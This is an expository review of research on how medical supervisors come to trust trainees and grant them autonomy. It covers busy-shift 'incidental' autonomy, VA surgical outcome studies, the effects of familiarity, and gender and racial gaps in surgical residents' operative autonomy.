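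Supervisors can also make a hard task safer before handing it over. One attending in Conroy and colleagues' study asked a trainee about her previous experience and walked her through the usual technique. The attending then gave the patient back to her and told her to call if she felt uncomfortable or the patient did not progress as expected. Conroy and colleagues compare such conversations to a negotiation. Trainees sometimes start them, as when one fellow offered to lead a family meeting alone if the attending was comfortable with that.

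### When nobody is free to supervise

The Sydney supervisors said that when the department was particularly busy, first-year doctors sometimes had to do tasks with little supervision. Kwan and colleagues call this counterintuitive because doctors might be expected to need more supervision under pressure. They suggest that treating patients promptly can take priority over supervisory precautions, up to some limit.

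Kwan and colleagues describe this as an increase in entrustment. Conroy and colleagues describe much the same thing as "incidental" autonomy, which a trainee has because the attending is running a clinic elsewhere or is on call from home. One attending called this independence "artificial". "Incidental" autonomy is the better description, because a full waiting room does not make a first-year doctor more trustworthy. It also fits the "fake trust" that new supervisors in Saudi Arabia described.

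A heavy workload can loosen or tighten supervision. In the emergency medicine focus groups, some attendings gave more autonomy when the department was busy and others became more directive. One said he did both. He gave "more rope" to a resident he already trusted, but gave one he did not trust a list of instructions and orders to report back. In a crisis, an attending may take over even from a trusted trainee. One intensive care attending took charge when a patient got worse and a lot was happening at once, and said this was not because of any doubt about the trainee.

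Who else is present also affects how closely physicians supervise. An emergency physician supervised less closely when a good nurse was in the room, because the nurse would fetch him if the resident did "something stupid". Intensive care attendings similarly relied on the fellow or on a colleague down the hall. Conroy and colleagues warn that this can distort ratings of individuals. A mediocre resident who works with an excellent fellow may get a good deal of independence, and a supervisor who later reports how little supervision was needed will credit the resident with the fellow's work.

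Time of day seems to matter mainly because it affects staffing. At night the attending may be at home, and Kwan and colleagues cite a report from under-resourced US hospitals in which trainees got more independence on night shifts, although their supervisors had not trusted them that far before. Residents in the emergency medicine focus groups, who rotated through a university hospital and an under-resourced inner-city one, also had more autonomy at the inner-city hospital, where supervision was sometimes minimal. Their skill can't explain the difference, since the same residents worked in both places, but differences in patients or attendings might.

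Incidental autonomy can lead to trust. Attendings told Conroy and colleagues that they considered how a trainee had managed alone when making later decisions, even if they had never chosen to leave the trainee alone. A resident who happens to be on duty on clinic days gets more chances to prove herself or fail.

Supervisors may not be sure how much of this is trust. In open-ended answers, 71% of the pediatric emergency attendings said they had no part in deciding which patients a resident saw. The resident took the next patient under the department's rules, which the attendings considered a matter of logistics. Yet when the survey listed possible factors in the same decision, more than two thirds ticked the resident's ability. Checklists may remind people of real influences or prompt them to tick whatever sounds sensible.

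### Operations with no supervisor scrubbed in

Hospital records avoid this problem because they do not depend on supervisors' explanations. In US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, nurses record whether the attending "scrubbed in" (washed and gowned to be able to operate). *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon* (Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a sample of 862,425 VA operations between 2004 and 2019 in which a resident was the primary surgeon. No attending had scrubbed in for 14.9% of them.

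The attending was still in the room in nine out of ten of these operations and nearby in the surgical suite in the rest. Residents operated with no attending in the room in 1.4% of the whole sample.

The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Kashner and colleagues published.

| Group of operations | No attending scrubbed in |
|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 17.5% |
| Patients with severe disease | 14.6% |
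| Patients whose disease constantly threatens their life | 13.7% |
| Urology | 26.7% |
| Orthopedic surgery | 21.0% |
| General surgery | 10.1% |
| Peripheral vascular surgery | 7.4% |
| Thoracic (chest) surgery | 3.8% |

Attendings scrubbed in more often for sicker patients, as the interviews would predict, but the differences were small. The type of surgery mattered far more. Complexity also varies within specialties. In *Why Not This Case?*, Tsui, Kunac and colleagues (2024) looked only at general and vascular operations in the VA and measured complexity by the points US insurers use to value a surgeon's work. Operations averaged 10.4 points when residents operated without a scrubbed attending and 14.8 when the attending scrubbed in to work with them.

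Hospitals also differed. Of the 122 in the sample, 31 had no operations in which a resident worked without a scrubbed attending. The rate of such operations was 17.2% in one group of highly complex hospitals and 7.1% in hospitals of medium complexity. Some hospitals may have stricter rules, fewer senior residents or a different mix of operations. They may also record the same kind of supervision differently, as Kashner and colleagues acknowledge.

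The yearly figures are another reason to doubt the recording. The share of operations without a scrubbed attending fell from about 19% in 2005 to 10% in 2019, but it jumped from 12.8% in 2015 to 24.5% in 2016 before returning to 11.5% in 2017. Surgeons' trust in residents is unlikely to have doubled for a year, so a change in coding or an error in the data seems more plausible.

Even accurate records show only what attendings allowed, not their reasons. An attending may have stayed unscrubbed because they trusted the trainee, because the operation was easy, or because they expected to be called away.

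### Why good outcomes do not settle the matter

The way attendings choose cases also makes it hard to tell whether this independence is safe. In the raw VA figures, 12.3 of every 1,000 patients died within 30 days when no attending had scrubbed in, compared with 14.5 when one had. Attendings had taken the harder operations and sicker patients, so the higher death rate in their cases doesn't show that their presence made surgery more dangerous.

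Oliver, Kunac and colleagues (2022), in *Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes*, matched 137,749 VA operations that residents performed without a scrubbed attending to similar operations in which the attending had scrubbed in. Deaths and complications were about equally common in both groups, and the researchers concluded that giving residents more autonomy is safe.

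Kashner and colleagues object that this result covers only the kind of operation that attendings already leave to residents. More than 700,000 operations with a scrubbed attending were not matched, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if attendings left those to residents too. The same objection applies to *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes of “Truly Autonomous” Senior Resident-Led with Consultant-Led Cardiac Surgery*, which found comparable results for 803 heart operations led by senior residents and matched operations led by consultants.

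Kashner and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened if the attendings who scrubbed in had not done so. After adjusting for differences between patients, operations and hospitals, they estimated about two additional deaths per 1,000 operations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 4.26). The two findings are compatible, because attendings may have judged correctly when to scrub in and when to step back.

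The estimate is reliable only if the records include everything that influenced both the attending's decision to scrub in and the patient's chances of survival. The urology results give some reason to doubt this, because in that specialty the model linked scrubbed attendings to more deaths. Perhaps urologists scrubbed in when they saw a danger that wasn't in the records. If attendings in other specialties did the same, the model would underestimate how much they helped. The researchers' statistical check found no sign of such unrecorded differences between patients, but this kind of check can miss them.

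Researchers might get around this problem by studying incidental autonomy, comparing patients' outcomes on days when the attending was away at a clinic with outcomes on other days in the same unit. Clinic days are fixed in advance, so they don't depend on how sick the patients are or how good the resident on duty is. The comparison could still be biased if attendings skipped the clinic whenever they were worried about leaving a resident alone with patients.

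## How trust changes as supervisor and trainee work together

A supervisor who works with the same trainee for months sees more of the trainee's work and can watch how they handle mistakes or criticism. The two also learn what to expect of each other. All of this could build well-founded trust, but they may also simply grow fond of each other.

More time together helps a supervisor most in judging how a trainee behaves in rare situations. In an invented example, trainees handle 60 cases a month with one supervisor and get into difficulty in 5% of them, so the supervisor sees each trainee in difficulty about three times a month. A careless trainee, who calls for help in time in half of these cases, has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three. A more careful trainee, who does so in 80% of them, has a 49% chance of failing at least once. Over a year, with 36 difficulties each, the careless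 trainee would call in time about 18 times and the careful one about 29, so the supervisor could usually tell them apart.

Supervisors interviewed for *How clinical supervisors develop trust in their trainees* usually judged a resident within hours to days, though the slowest took a week or two. Some began with a "leap of faith" and others with close supervision, but both groups checked residents' work behind the scenes at first.

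### What repeated contact reveals

For *How preceptors develop trust in continuity clinic residents*, Penner, Hauer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 physicians who supervise residents at two clinics in San Francisco. Residents there attend about 150 half-day sessions over three years, and each has the same supervisor for at least one year. Repeated meetings let supervisors see patterns in how residents prepared, reasoned and followed through. Supervisors could also see whether residents had acted on their feedback, and trusted them more when they had. A supervisor who had known a patient for years noticed immediately when a resident missed an important part of the history.

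Even so, supervisors saw little of what residents did between visits. They rarely checked the orders that residents placed after an appointment, and a patient might return months later to a different supervisor. One supervisor said that if a resident was supposed to check on a patient after a week, the supervisor would probably have forgotten by then. Supervisors mostly assumed that residents did this work properly. After working with a resident for a long time, they had good evidence of how the resident behaved in the clinic, but much less evidence of whether the resident responded to test results.

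There is less evidence that shared expectations build trust. Many supervisors in the hospital interviews judged residents against what they would have done themselves, so an unfamiliar approach could look like a mistake. Some said their trust was restored when a resident explained why they had decided differently. Residents can give such explanations on the first day, though a supervisor who has heard several may be quicker to recognize a difference in style.

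A supervisor's first impression of a trainee does not necessarily change with more time together. Bonnie, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship*, held focus groups with 15 general practice trainers and 34 trainees in the Netherlands. Both groups described a "click" at the first meeting, and one trainer called the first impression "virtually immutable". Raters in the video experiments readily revised their first impressions when asked for a second rating, but trainers on the job are not asked for one.

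### Year-long clerkships

Medical students traditionally spend six to eight weeks in one specialty and then move to the next. In a longitudinal integrated clerkship, they instead work in several specialties over most of a year, with the same supervisors and often the same patients. Hirsh, Holmboe and ten Cate (2014) argue in *Time to Trust* that short rotations give supervisors too little time to learn a student's strengths and limits, so they keep watching students who may be ready for more independence. Hirsh and colleagues compare this "defensive training" to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests of doubtful value to protect themselves from lawsuits.

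*Time to Trust* also cites a study of three internal medicine residencies in which residents and nonphysician staff said that patient care often suffered when residents changed rotations. Faculty were the least aware of this. However, the paper is a commentary with no new data, and the study concerns disruption to care, not the accuracy of supervisors' trust.

*Faculty Entrustment of Students in the Core Clerkships* (Trowbridge, Ford and colleagues, 2019) compared a nine-month clerkship with traditional rotations in Maine. At the end of the year, 64 supervisors from the clerkship and 31 from the rotations rated how far they typically entrusted students with 13 activities, on a scale from 0 (the supervisor was in the room) to 10 (the student acted alone).

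| Activity | Nine-month clerkship, median | Short rotations, median |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a history and examining a patient | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Documenting a visit | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Presenting a case | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Performing general procedures | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Supervisors in the nine-month clerkship gave significantly higher ratings than those in the short rotations for 12 of the 13 activities, all except working in a team with other professions. Exam scores did not differ significantly between 20 students from the clerkship and 15 from the short rotations, so better knowledge probably does not explain the higher ratings.

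There are other possible explanations besides familiarity. All the short rotations took place in one large hospital, while 36% of the supervisors in the nine-month clerkship worked in hospitals with 25 or fewer beds, where patients may have been less sick. Fewer than half of the invited supervisors replied. Timing may also have mattered. Supervisors in the nine-month clerkship had just seen their students at the end of the year, while those in the short rotations had taught some of theirs months earlier, when the students were less experienced. Trowbridge and colleagues did not measure how well each supervisor knew the students.

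### How residents come to trust interns

Senior residents supervise interns and often share their patients, so they see work that an attending might miss. For *How Residents Develop Trust in Interns*, Sheu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2016) interviewed 29 internal medicine residents at one institution and then surveyed residents in five programs. Of 478 residents, 376 used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how much various factors influenced their trust.

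| Factor | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Intern's reliability | 86.3 |
| Access to the electronic medical record | 79.8 |
| Intern's competence | 76.4 |
| Intern's tendency to make errors | 75.8 |
| Limits on duty hours | 73.1 |
| Characteristics of the patients | 71.9 |

Reliability came out about ten points above competence. According to Mullaney's *How 1st year interns can establish trust with resident supervisors*, reliability included setting priorities, following through and seeking help when needed. A resident can learn whether an intern follows through only by being there when a task is due, so repeated contact helps.

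Two of the other factors, electronic records and duty-hour limits, also affect what residents can observe. Electronic records let residents follow an intern's work from a distance. Duty-hour limits require residents to take over interns' tasks when the interns have days off, which shows residents how thorough the interns have been. For example, a resident covering an intern's patients for a day may find that one still has no follow-up appointment, although nothing in the intern's presentation suggested this.

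Sheu and colleagues concluded that trust depended mainly on the intern and the context. Their model included the relationship between resident and intern, but none of the top-rated factors came from it. When residents trust familiar interns, having seen them finish their work may therefore matter more than getting on well with them. But the residents were reporting their own reasons, and they may have understated how much liking an intern mattered.

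### Surgeons who have worked with the resident before

Sandhu, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Greater faculty familiarity with residents improves intraoperative entrustment*, observed 56 surgeons and 73 residents in 225 operations at Michigan Medicine. Observers scored how much the surgeon entrusted to the resident. The average score was 2.48 when the surgeon was slightly familiar with the resident, 2.57 when moderately familiar and 2.84 when extremely familiar.

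The difference of 0.36 points may partly reflect seniority, since surgeons have had more time to get to know senior residents, who are also more skilled. A later study, *Faculty Entrustment and Resident Entrustability* (Millar, Matusko and colleagues, 2024), used the same scoring tool, with a scale from 1 to 4, for 338 operations in four programs. Residents' average readiness score rose from 1.44 in the first year to 3.24 in the sixth year or later, or about 0.36 points per year. Surgeons' entrustment scores very closely matched these readiness scores. If the residents whom Michigan surgeons knew extremely well were on average one year ahead of those they knew slightly, seniority alone could account for the difference.

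*Repeat Attending Exposure Influences Operative Autonomy in Endocrine Surgical Procedures* (2020) comes closer to separating familiarity from experience. It analyzed 261 evaluations of thyroid and parathyroid operations involving 36 trainees and six surgeons at one institution. The more often a trainee had operated with a surgeon, the higher that surgeon rated the trainee's performance and autonomy. For parathyroid operations, the number a trainee had done predicted whether surgeons considered the trainee ready for independent practice, but not significantly once the analysis accounted for how often the pair had worked together.

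A surgeon may therefore give more freedom to a trainee who has done ten operations with them than to one who has done ten spread among five surgeons. The trainee might have learned the operation better from consistent teaching, or only learned how this surgeon likes it done. The study included six surgeons, all at one institution, so it can't show whether a surgeon elsewhere would have found the trainee equally ready.

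In the vignette experiment with pediatric critical care faculty, the supervisor's relationship with the fellow affected supervision. The fellow's level of training was varied separately, so this effect can be distinguished from that of seniority. This experiment is the best evidence that familiarity itself changes decisions, although the patients and fellows were imaginary.

### Being trusted too little or too much

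Trainees have to work out how much their supervisors trust them. Gin and colleagues interviewed pediatric residents and asked each to recall one situation from their first year in which a senior resident had trusted them too little, one in which the trust was about right, and one in which it was too much.

| Level of trust | How residents recognized it | What they said it did |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | Micromanagement, easy tasks, exclusion from decisions | Lowered their confidence, limited their learning and left them feeling marginal to the patient's care |
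| About right | Tasks that matched their skill, an available supervisor, open communication | Gave them confidence, tailored guidance and a sense that the patient was theirs |
| Too much | Tasks beyond their skill, an absent or overloaded supervisor | Pushed some to decide and learn, but left others feeling lost and worried about patient safety |

The residents judged whether they were trusted the right amount by comparing the difficulty of the task with the support available. A resident caring for a very sick patient could feel appropriately trusted if the supervisor stayed close, but trusted too much if nobody was available. One resident said that too much trust pushed them to make decisions but felt like "learning in the dark". Residents who managed such a situation sometimes gained confidence, while those who could not were left with doubt and fear.

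Residents may also misread how much their supervisors trust them. Many of the situations they described as too much trust arose because the supervisor was busy, so the supervisor may not have trusted them. Some also noticed that supervisors watched them more directly early in a rotation, which may reflect caution toward anyone new. The study relied on residents' own views of how much trust they deserved and did not compare these with supervisors' opinions or patients' outcomes, so residents who felt undertrusted may have been less ready than they thought.

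Trainees' trust in their supervisor also matters, because it affects what they tell the supervisor. In focus groups held by Bonnie and colleagues, trainees found it easier to discuss problems with a trainer who was accessible and took a personal interest in them. One trainee who had no "click" with a trainer found it harder to show vulnerability. Good relationships could therefore give supervisors more accurate information about trainees' weaknesses, and could also make supervisors like the trainees more.

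### Losing trust and regaining it

An intern who overlooks a laboratory value or orders the wrong drug can lose a senior resident's trust. Mullaney reports that residents said interns could regain it by responding to feedback and making fewer errors. Regaining trust this way requires continued contact, so if the error happens in the last week of a rotation, the supervisor will probably never see whether the intern improved.

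Supervisors interviewed for *How clinical supervisors develop trust in their trainees* described a few occasions when they had trusted a resident too much. In most of these cases, the resident generally made good decisions but did not know how to manage an especially complex patient and did not get help quickly. Other residents had seemed more confident than their ability justified, or had done a procedure above their level unsupervised. After such experiences, supervisors found it harder to trust.

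Concealing a fact should damage trust for longer than making an honest error. If a resident misjudges a dose, the supervisor can check her next few prescriptions, but if she hides a missed test, the supervisor has reason to doubt all her earlier reports, and new ones do not help restore trust unless someone verifies them. One Dutch trainer grew suspicious when a trainee told only "success stories" but patients or the practice assistant gave conflicting accounts. Trainers also valued openness about cases that had gone badly, so admitting an error may help preserve trust.

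That argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have followed supervisors and trainees after a trainee concealed something to see whether trust recovered. The evidence on repairing trust consists mostly of what supervisors remember about ordinary mistakes, and little of it covers whether they changed how they supervised. Some supervisors who had started with little trust found it hard to loosen their supervision even after they came to trust the resident more. One attending in British Columbia thought less of a resident after a lapse but supervised no differently.

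How a supervisor responds to an error may influence whether the trainee reports the next one, because a trainee who expects help rather than a reprimand has less to lose by admitting a mistake. In *Building bridges in the emergency room*, junior residents said they came to trust attendings partly by seeing them follow up on the residents' errors.

### Knowledge or leniency?

Familiarity might also make supervisors too generous. *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education* lists "buddy bias", in which supervisors give higher ratings to trainees they know, for social reasons. Trainees interviewed for *The introduction of workplace-based assessment into postgraduate medical training in South Africa* expected supervisors to give good marks to trainees they got on with and lower marks to those they didn't. The trainees were describing fears about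 a new system, so the interviews do not establish how often this happens.

The higher average ratings in Maine and Michigan could reflect either better judgment or more leniency. Suppose a supervisor meets ten trainees, eight of them competent, and cautiously rates all ten at 2.5 out of 4. If a year later the supervisor has learned who is competent, the eight get a 4 and the other two get a 1. If the supervisor has only become more lenient, all ten might get 3.4. The average is 3.4 in both cases, so researchers should check whether familiarity widens the gap between strong and weak trainees' ratings, not just whether it raises the average.

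Researchers could also check whether surgeons give familiar residents more freedom than their performance warrants. *What factors influence attending surgeon decisions about resident autonomy*, the analysis of 7,297 operations, did not include familiarity among its four predictors. Adding it would help, but the surgeons rated both autonomy and performance, so fondness for a resident could raise both ratings. To avoid that problem, a surgeon who does not know the resident could rate the performance from a video of the operation.

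Evidence suggests that familiarity gives supervisors some knowledge of a trainee but does not replace observation. Penner and colleagues found that long relationships did not always lead to trust, which suggests that familiarity does not simply make supervisors lenient. The cardiology supervisors in Sibbald's study already knew their trainees but still changed many of their ratings after watching them handle a case.

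Many supervisors don't work with a trainee long enough to know them well or grow too fond of them. A student on a short rotation may work with a supervisor for only a few days. In the San Francisco clinics, supervisors who had no history with a resident tended to rely on year of training, and one was willing to trust a third-year resident they had "never worked with". When they had doubts, they sometimes asked colleagues who knew the resident better. Hospital supervisors often also received a report from the previous attending, but one said it usually amounted to little more than "resident is great". Some preferred to ignore such reports and form their own impression.

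## Gender, race and the autonomy surgeons grant

Supervisors may also treat equally capable trainees differently because of gender or race. Surgery has the best data for testing this, because surgeons and residents have recorded how much the resident did, and how well, after tens of thousands of operations.

### Rating an operation by phone

Much of this evidence comes from SIMPL, a smartphone app for rating trainees' operations. After an operation, the surgeon and the resident separately rate operative autonomy, meaning how much of the operation the resident performed without the surgeon's help. They each choose the level on the four-level Zwisch scale that describes more than half of the critical parts.

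| Zwisch level | What the surgeon does | What the resident does |
|---|---|---|
| Show and tell | Operates and explains | Watches and assists |
| Active help | Leads the resident through the steps | Carries out steps under direction |
| Passive help | Assists and follows the resident's lead | Leads the operation, with help when needed |
| Supervision only | Watches for safety and gives little or no advice | Operates without the surgeon's help |

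They also rate the resident's performance on five levels, from critical deficiency to exceptional, and say whether the case was in the easiest, average or hardest third of similar cases. According to *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool*, the goal of training is to reach "passive help" for autonomy and "practice ready" for performance. Researchers often call the top two Zwisch levels "meaningful autonomy".

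The surgeon and resident cannot see each other's ratings until both have submitted them, so the resident cannot copy the surgeon's answer. But ratings are voluntary, and people may not rate operations that went badly. The same surgeon also rates both autonomy and performance, so one rating may influence the other through a halo effect.

### How large the gender gap is

Meyerson, Sternbach and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Gender on Resident Autonomy in the Operating room*, studied thoracic surgery at seven academic centers, using an earlier app based on the same scale. Surgeons reported meaningful autonomy in 30.3% of their evaluations of women and 36.7% of their evaluations of men. The gap was wider in residents' reports, which recorded meaningful autonomy in 19.3% of women's evaluations and 33.3% of men's. Gender still predicted autonomy after the researchers controlled for case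 difficulty and level of training.

However, only about six of the 33 residents were women, so one or two of them could have produced much of the gap. The difference between the surgeons' two percentages is also small enough that chance alone would produce it about one time in six. The published P value of .02 presumably comes from comparing all four levels.

In general surgery, 412 residents and 524 surgeons at 14 programs evaluated 8,900 cases over nine months. Women again received less autonomy than men, even after adjustment for training level, the difficulty of the procedure and the patient, the surgeon's sex, and the program. The gap was widest in the fourth year.

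The largest analysis, *Autonomy in the Operating Room* (2021), used 94,619 evaluations from 71 residency and fellowship programs in several surgical specialties. It compared men and women at the same level of training who did the same procedure under the same attending. Attendings rated women's autonomy 0.02 points lower on the four-point scale, equivalent to rating one operation in 50 a level lower. In the hardest third of cases, the gap was 0.05 points, or one operation in 20. There was no significant gap at the start of training, but one emerged as trainees advanced.

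Even with so many ratings, a gap of 0.02 points is hard to establish. The analysis of attendings' ratings adjusted for similarity among ratings by the same attending, but not among ratings of the same trainee. A few unusually strong or weak trainees with many ratings could therefore affect the result more than the P value of .008 accounts for.

The gap looks larger in neurosurgery. *Gender Differences in Operative Autonomy Using the Surgical Autonomy Program* (2024) analyzed 11,894 cases logged by 128 residents, 32 of them women, in eight US departments. Attendings and residents rated autonomy on a different four-level scale, from assisting the surgeon to operating solo. After adjustment for year of training, case difficulty, department and the attending's gender, women's odds of a higher autonomy rating from attendings were 19% lower than men's. If men reached a given level in half their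 cases, women would reach it in about 45%. The gap between women and men was about as large as the drop in autonomy from an average case to a hard one.

### Autonomy compared with performance

In *Resident autonomy in the operating room: Does gender matter?*, Hoops, Heston and colleagues (2019) examined whether worse performance by women could justify a gap in autonomy. They used feedback forms from laparoscopic operations and scores on standardized skills-laboratory tasks at one institution. Among the 106 residents, women received more guidance than men, although the two groups' technical performance was similar. The difference in guidance remained after adjustment for performance, year of training and features of the case.

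Laboratory scores are valuable because they don't depend on the attending who decided how much to help the resident. But they measure only technical skill, and an attending may also guide a resident closely because of doubts about the resident's judgment.

In the 71-program analysis, women's autonomy ratings were 0.020 points lower than men's, a statistically significant gap. Attendings also rated women's performance 0.012 points lower, but that gap was not significant (P = .066). Because the two gaps differ by only 0.008 points, they are weak evidence that something other than performance explains the difference in autonomy. The hardest cases provide better evidence, since the gap there was 0.050 points in autonomy and only 0.011 in performance.

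Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback Differ*, compared autonomy and performance ratings for 2,683 operations at 54 general surgery programs. Surgeons gave male and female residents almost identical autonomy ratings, with "active help" in 55% of operations for both. But they rated men as inexperienced with the procedure in 17.5% of operations, compared with 12.1% for women. When the researchers put both ratings on scales with a maximum of 5 and subtracted performance from autonomy, they found that men received significantly more autonomy relative to their performance than women did.

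Based on the published counts, the average difference is about 0.07 points, because women performed slightly better than men but got about the same autonomy. Subtracting one rating from the other probably exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that a resident who performs one point better should get one full point more autonomy. If surgeons instead gave any resident half a point more, equal treatment would give women about 0.04 points more autonomy than men, since their performance ratings were about 0.08 points higher. They got 0.01 points more, a shortfall of 0.03. Comparing men and women with the same performance rating avoids this problem, and Filiberto and colleagues found no significant difference at any performance level.

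Their sample was also unusual because it included only operations for which the surgeon had dictated comments, less than 3% of the attending evaluations in the database. It had no "show and tell" operations because the app has no performance rating for residents at that level, so the analysis could not have detected whether surgeons kept women there more often than men.

The studies differ a good deal in what they take into account:

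| Study | Case difficulty | Resident's performance | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues | Adjusted for | Not included | Considered gender and specialty |
| *Autonomy in the Operating Room* | Compared within procedures, and hardest cases separately | Analyzed separately | Compared residents under the same attending |
| *Gender Differences in Operative Autonomy Using the Surgical Autonomy Program* | Adjusted for | Not included | Adjusted for gender and department |
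| Hoops and colleagues | Adjusted for features of the case | Adjusted for | Recorded gender |
| Filiberto and colleagues | Repeated the analysis without the hardest cases | Subtracted from autonomy | Analyzed male and female attendings separately |

If surgeons underrate women's performance as well as giving them less autonomy, adjusting for performance will make some of the bias look justified. For this reason, *Autonomy in the Operating Room* left performance out of its analysis of autonomy. Without the adjustment, however, a real difference in performance could look like bias. An independent measure of skill, such as a rating by someone who watches a video without knowing who is operating, would help with both problems.

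### Studies that found no gap

Filiberto and colleagues cite two studies in which trained observers, rather than the surgeons themselves, scored how much surgeons entrusted to residents. Neither found an association between entrustment and the resident's gender. Surgeons may have treated residents more equally because someone was watching, or surgeons' own ratings in other studies may have exaggerated the gender difference.

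A later set of 337 observed operations, involving 149 residents and 97 surgeons, also showed no overall gender difference in entrustment, but at one site men scored higher on both readiness and entrustment. A national average can mask gaps in a few programs, though a gap at a single program may reflect the particular residents there that year.

Ratings of entrustable professional activities show a similar pattern. Filiberto and colleagues describe a study of general surgery residents in which faculty gave men and women similar entrustment levels, but women rated themselves lower than men rated themselves.

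*Comparison of Performance Score for Female and Male Residents in General Surgery* (Skjold-Ødegaard, Ersdal and colleagues, 2021) reports that women received higher scores than men in one Norwegian department, even though the men had used the simulator about twice as often in the previous week. The study collected ratings from 165 appendix removals by 19 junior residents. Supervisors scored each step from 1 (the supervisor had to do it) to 5 (the resident did it safely without guidance), with 6 for exceptional work, so the score combines performance with autonomy.

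Skjold-Ødegaard and colleagues suggest that Nordic gender equality might help explain the result. With so few residents, a handful of capable women could also explain it. Much of the analysis concerns how closely residents and supervisors agreed rather than how high the scores were. The result also conflicts less with the American studies than it seems to, because the residents were junior and performing a basic operation, and the 71-program analysis found no gap early in training.

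### Residents' race and the number of operations

Studies of residents' race have mostly measured how many operations residents perform. Eruchalu, Etheridge and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Operative Experience among General Surgery Residents*, analyzed the case logs of 1,343 residents who graduated from 20 US programs between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment, the 65 Black residents had performed 76 fewer operations than White residents (95% confidence interval 43 to 109). Both groups' totals rose at similar rates over the decade, so the gap persisted.

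Most of the shortfall (69 operations) was in cases that residents performed as surgeon before their chief year, the final year of residency. Programs looking for the cause should therefore start with how they assign junior residents to operations.

A case log shows how many operations a resident took part in, but not how much help the surgeon gave. A Black resident with fewer cases than a White colleague might have had as much independence in each case, or less. Case numbers and independence can also affect each other, since a resident who operates less gets less practice and may then earn less independence.

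HealthDay's *About One-Third of Surgical Residents Lack Meaningful Mentorship* (2024) describes a national survey that offers indirect evidence about autonomy. Non-White or Hispanic residents were less likely than non-Hispanic White residents to report meaningful mentorship, and residents with such mentorship reported more operative autonomy. Mentors may help residents get more independence, or surgeons may choose to mentor the residents they already trust.

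*Gender Differences in Case Volume Among Ophthalmology Resident Graduates, 2014-2023* (Culican, Syed and colleagues, 2025) examined the surgical logs of all 4,811 graduates of accredited US ophthalmology programs over ten years. Residents from racial and ethnic groups underrepresented in medicine logged about 5% fewer procedures in total than other residents, but they logged more in two categories and did not differ significantly in cataract surgery. Women logged 7.4% fewer procedures than men, including 4.4% fewer cataract operations. On average, every group far exceeded the required minimum.

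Male and female surgical trainees can differ in case volume without differing in autonomy. A study of British orthopedic trainees found that men performed 3% more operations as lead surgeon but had similar autonomy to women. In New Zealand, women finished five years of general surgery training having done an average of 140 major operations without the senior surgeon scrubbed in, compared with 198 for men. That gap could reflect women doing fewer operations, senior surgeons scrubbing in with them more often, or both.

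*Operative experience in essential emergency general surgery procedures*, also from New Zealand, found that women were less likely than men to reach a set level of autonomous operating in four of ten emergency procedures. The analysis included training year and case volume, so differences in volume do not seem to fully explain this gap.

### Patients' race and sex

Surgeons may also give residents more independence with some patients than with others. Researchers using Veterans Affairs (VA) records had found that residents operated without a scrubbed attending more often when the patient was Black. They expected attendings to be less involved, and residents to have more autonomy, when the patient was a woman too.

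*Patient inequities in affording surgical resident operative autonomy* (2023) covered 618,578 general and vascular operations from 2004 to 2019. Residents operated without a scrubbed attending in 6.3% of operations on men and 5.3% of operations on women.

This small difference may arise because men and women need different operations. In the same VA data, Tsui and colleagues found that residents operated without a scrubbed attending mainly in simpler cases. Women would have fewer resident-led operations, even without any bias against residents or patients, if their operations were more complex or if surgeons wanted a senior person present for procedures they rarely did on veterans.

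The finding about Black patients may partly reflect where they were treated, because VA hospitals differ widely in how often residents operate without a scrubbed attending. In a hypothetical example, this happens in 15% of operations at one hospital, which has 500 Black and 500 White patients, and in 5% at another, which has 100 Black and 900 White patients. Each hospital treats both groups identically, but the combined rate is 13.3% for Black patients and 8.6% for White patients.

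Such a pattern could still be unfair, whether or not it harms Black patients, since they would do more than their share to help train surgeons. The matched VA comparisons found similar outcomes with and without a scrubbed attending, but only for the kinds of operations that attendings already leave to residents.

### Bias, confidence and case assignment

Bias among surgeons, including female surgeons, may explain why female trainees in some studies receive less autonomy than men with similar performance. In *Autonomy in the Operating Room*, female attendings rated women's autonomy 0.14 points lower than men's in the hardest cases, while male attendings showed no significant gap. In easier cases, only male attendings rated women significantly lower. In a separate set of 10,967 general surgery evaluations, female attendings rated women lower overall, while male attendings did so only in the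 most complex cases.

Female surgeons can hold the same stereotypes as male surgeons, so these results are not evidence against bias. But the ratings cannot show a surgeon's motive. A surgeon might give a female resident more help because of doubts about her ability, because she asked for it, or to teach her more.

Differences in confidence may also explain the gap, since surgeons told interviewers that they let confident residents do more. Women in the 71-program study rated their own autonomy and performance about 0.07 points lower than men rated theirs, even when attendings had rated them the same. Both men and women rated themselves lower than their attendings did, so the women may have been too modest or the attendings too generous. Culican and colleagues cite a simulation study in which female plastic surgery trainees reported less confidence than men, although their objective performance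 did not differ.

This evidence shows that a confidence gap exists in some settings, but not that it causes the gap in autonomy. A resident who gets less independence has good reason to feel less confident. The Norwegian women received high scores from their supervisors and also rated themselves highly.

Women might also ask for independence less often. Culican and colleagues note that people may see an assertive man as confident but call a woman who behaves the same way arrogant, which gives her a reason to hold back. The rating databases contain little that could test whether women ask less. In the operations Filiberto's team analyzed, male residents started the evaluation in 61% of their cases and female residents in 57% of theirs. But starting an evaluation is a request for feedback after the operation, and a resident who seeks feedback may not ask to lead the next case.

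Case assignment also differs by gender. Attendings in the 71-program study placed 24% of men's cases and 22% of women's in the hardest third. This difference cannot directly explain why women had less autonomy overall. Residents usually get less autonomy in hard cases, so having fewer of them should raise women's average. It could matter indirectly if women got less practice with hard operations and surgeons then trusted them less in those operations. This would fit a gap that grows during training and is widest in the hardest cases. However, women may have been assigned as many hard cases as men but logged fewer of them, and in the 337 observed operations women took part in more hard cases than men did.

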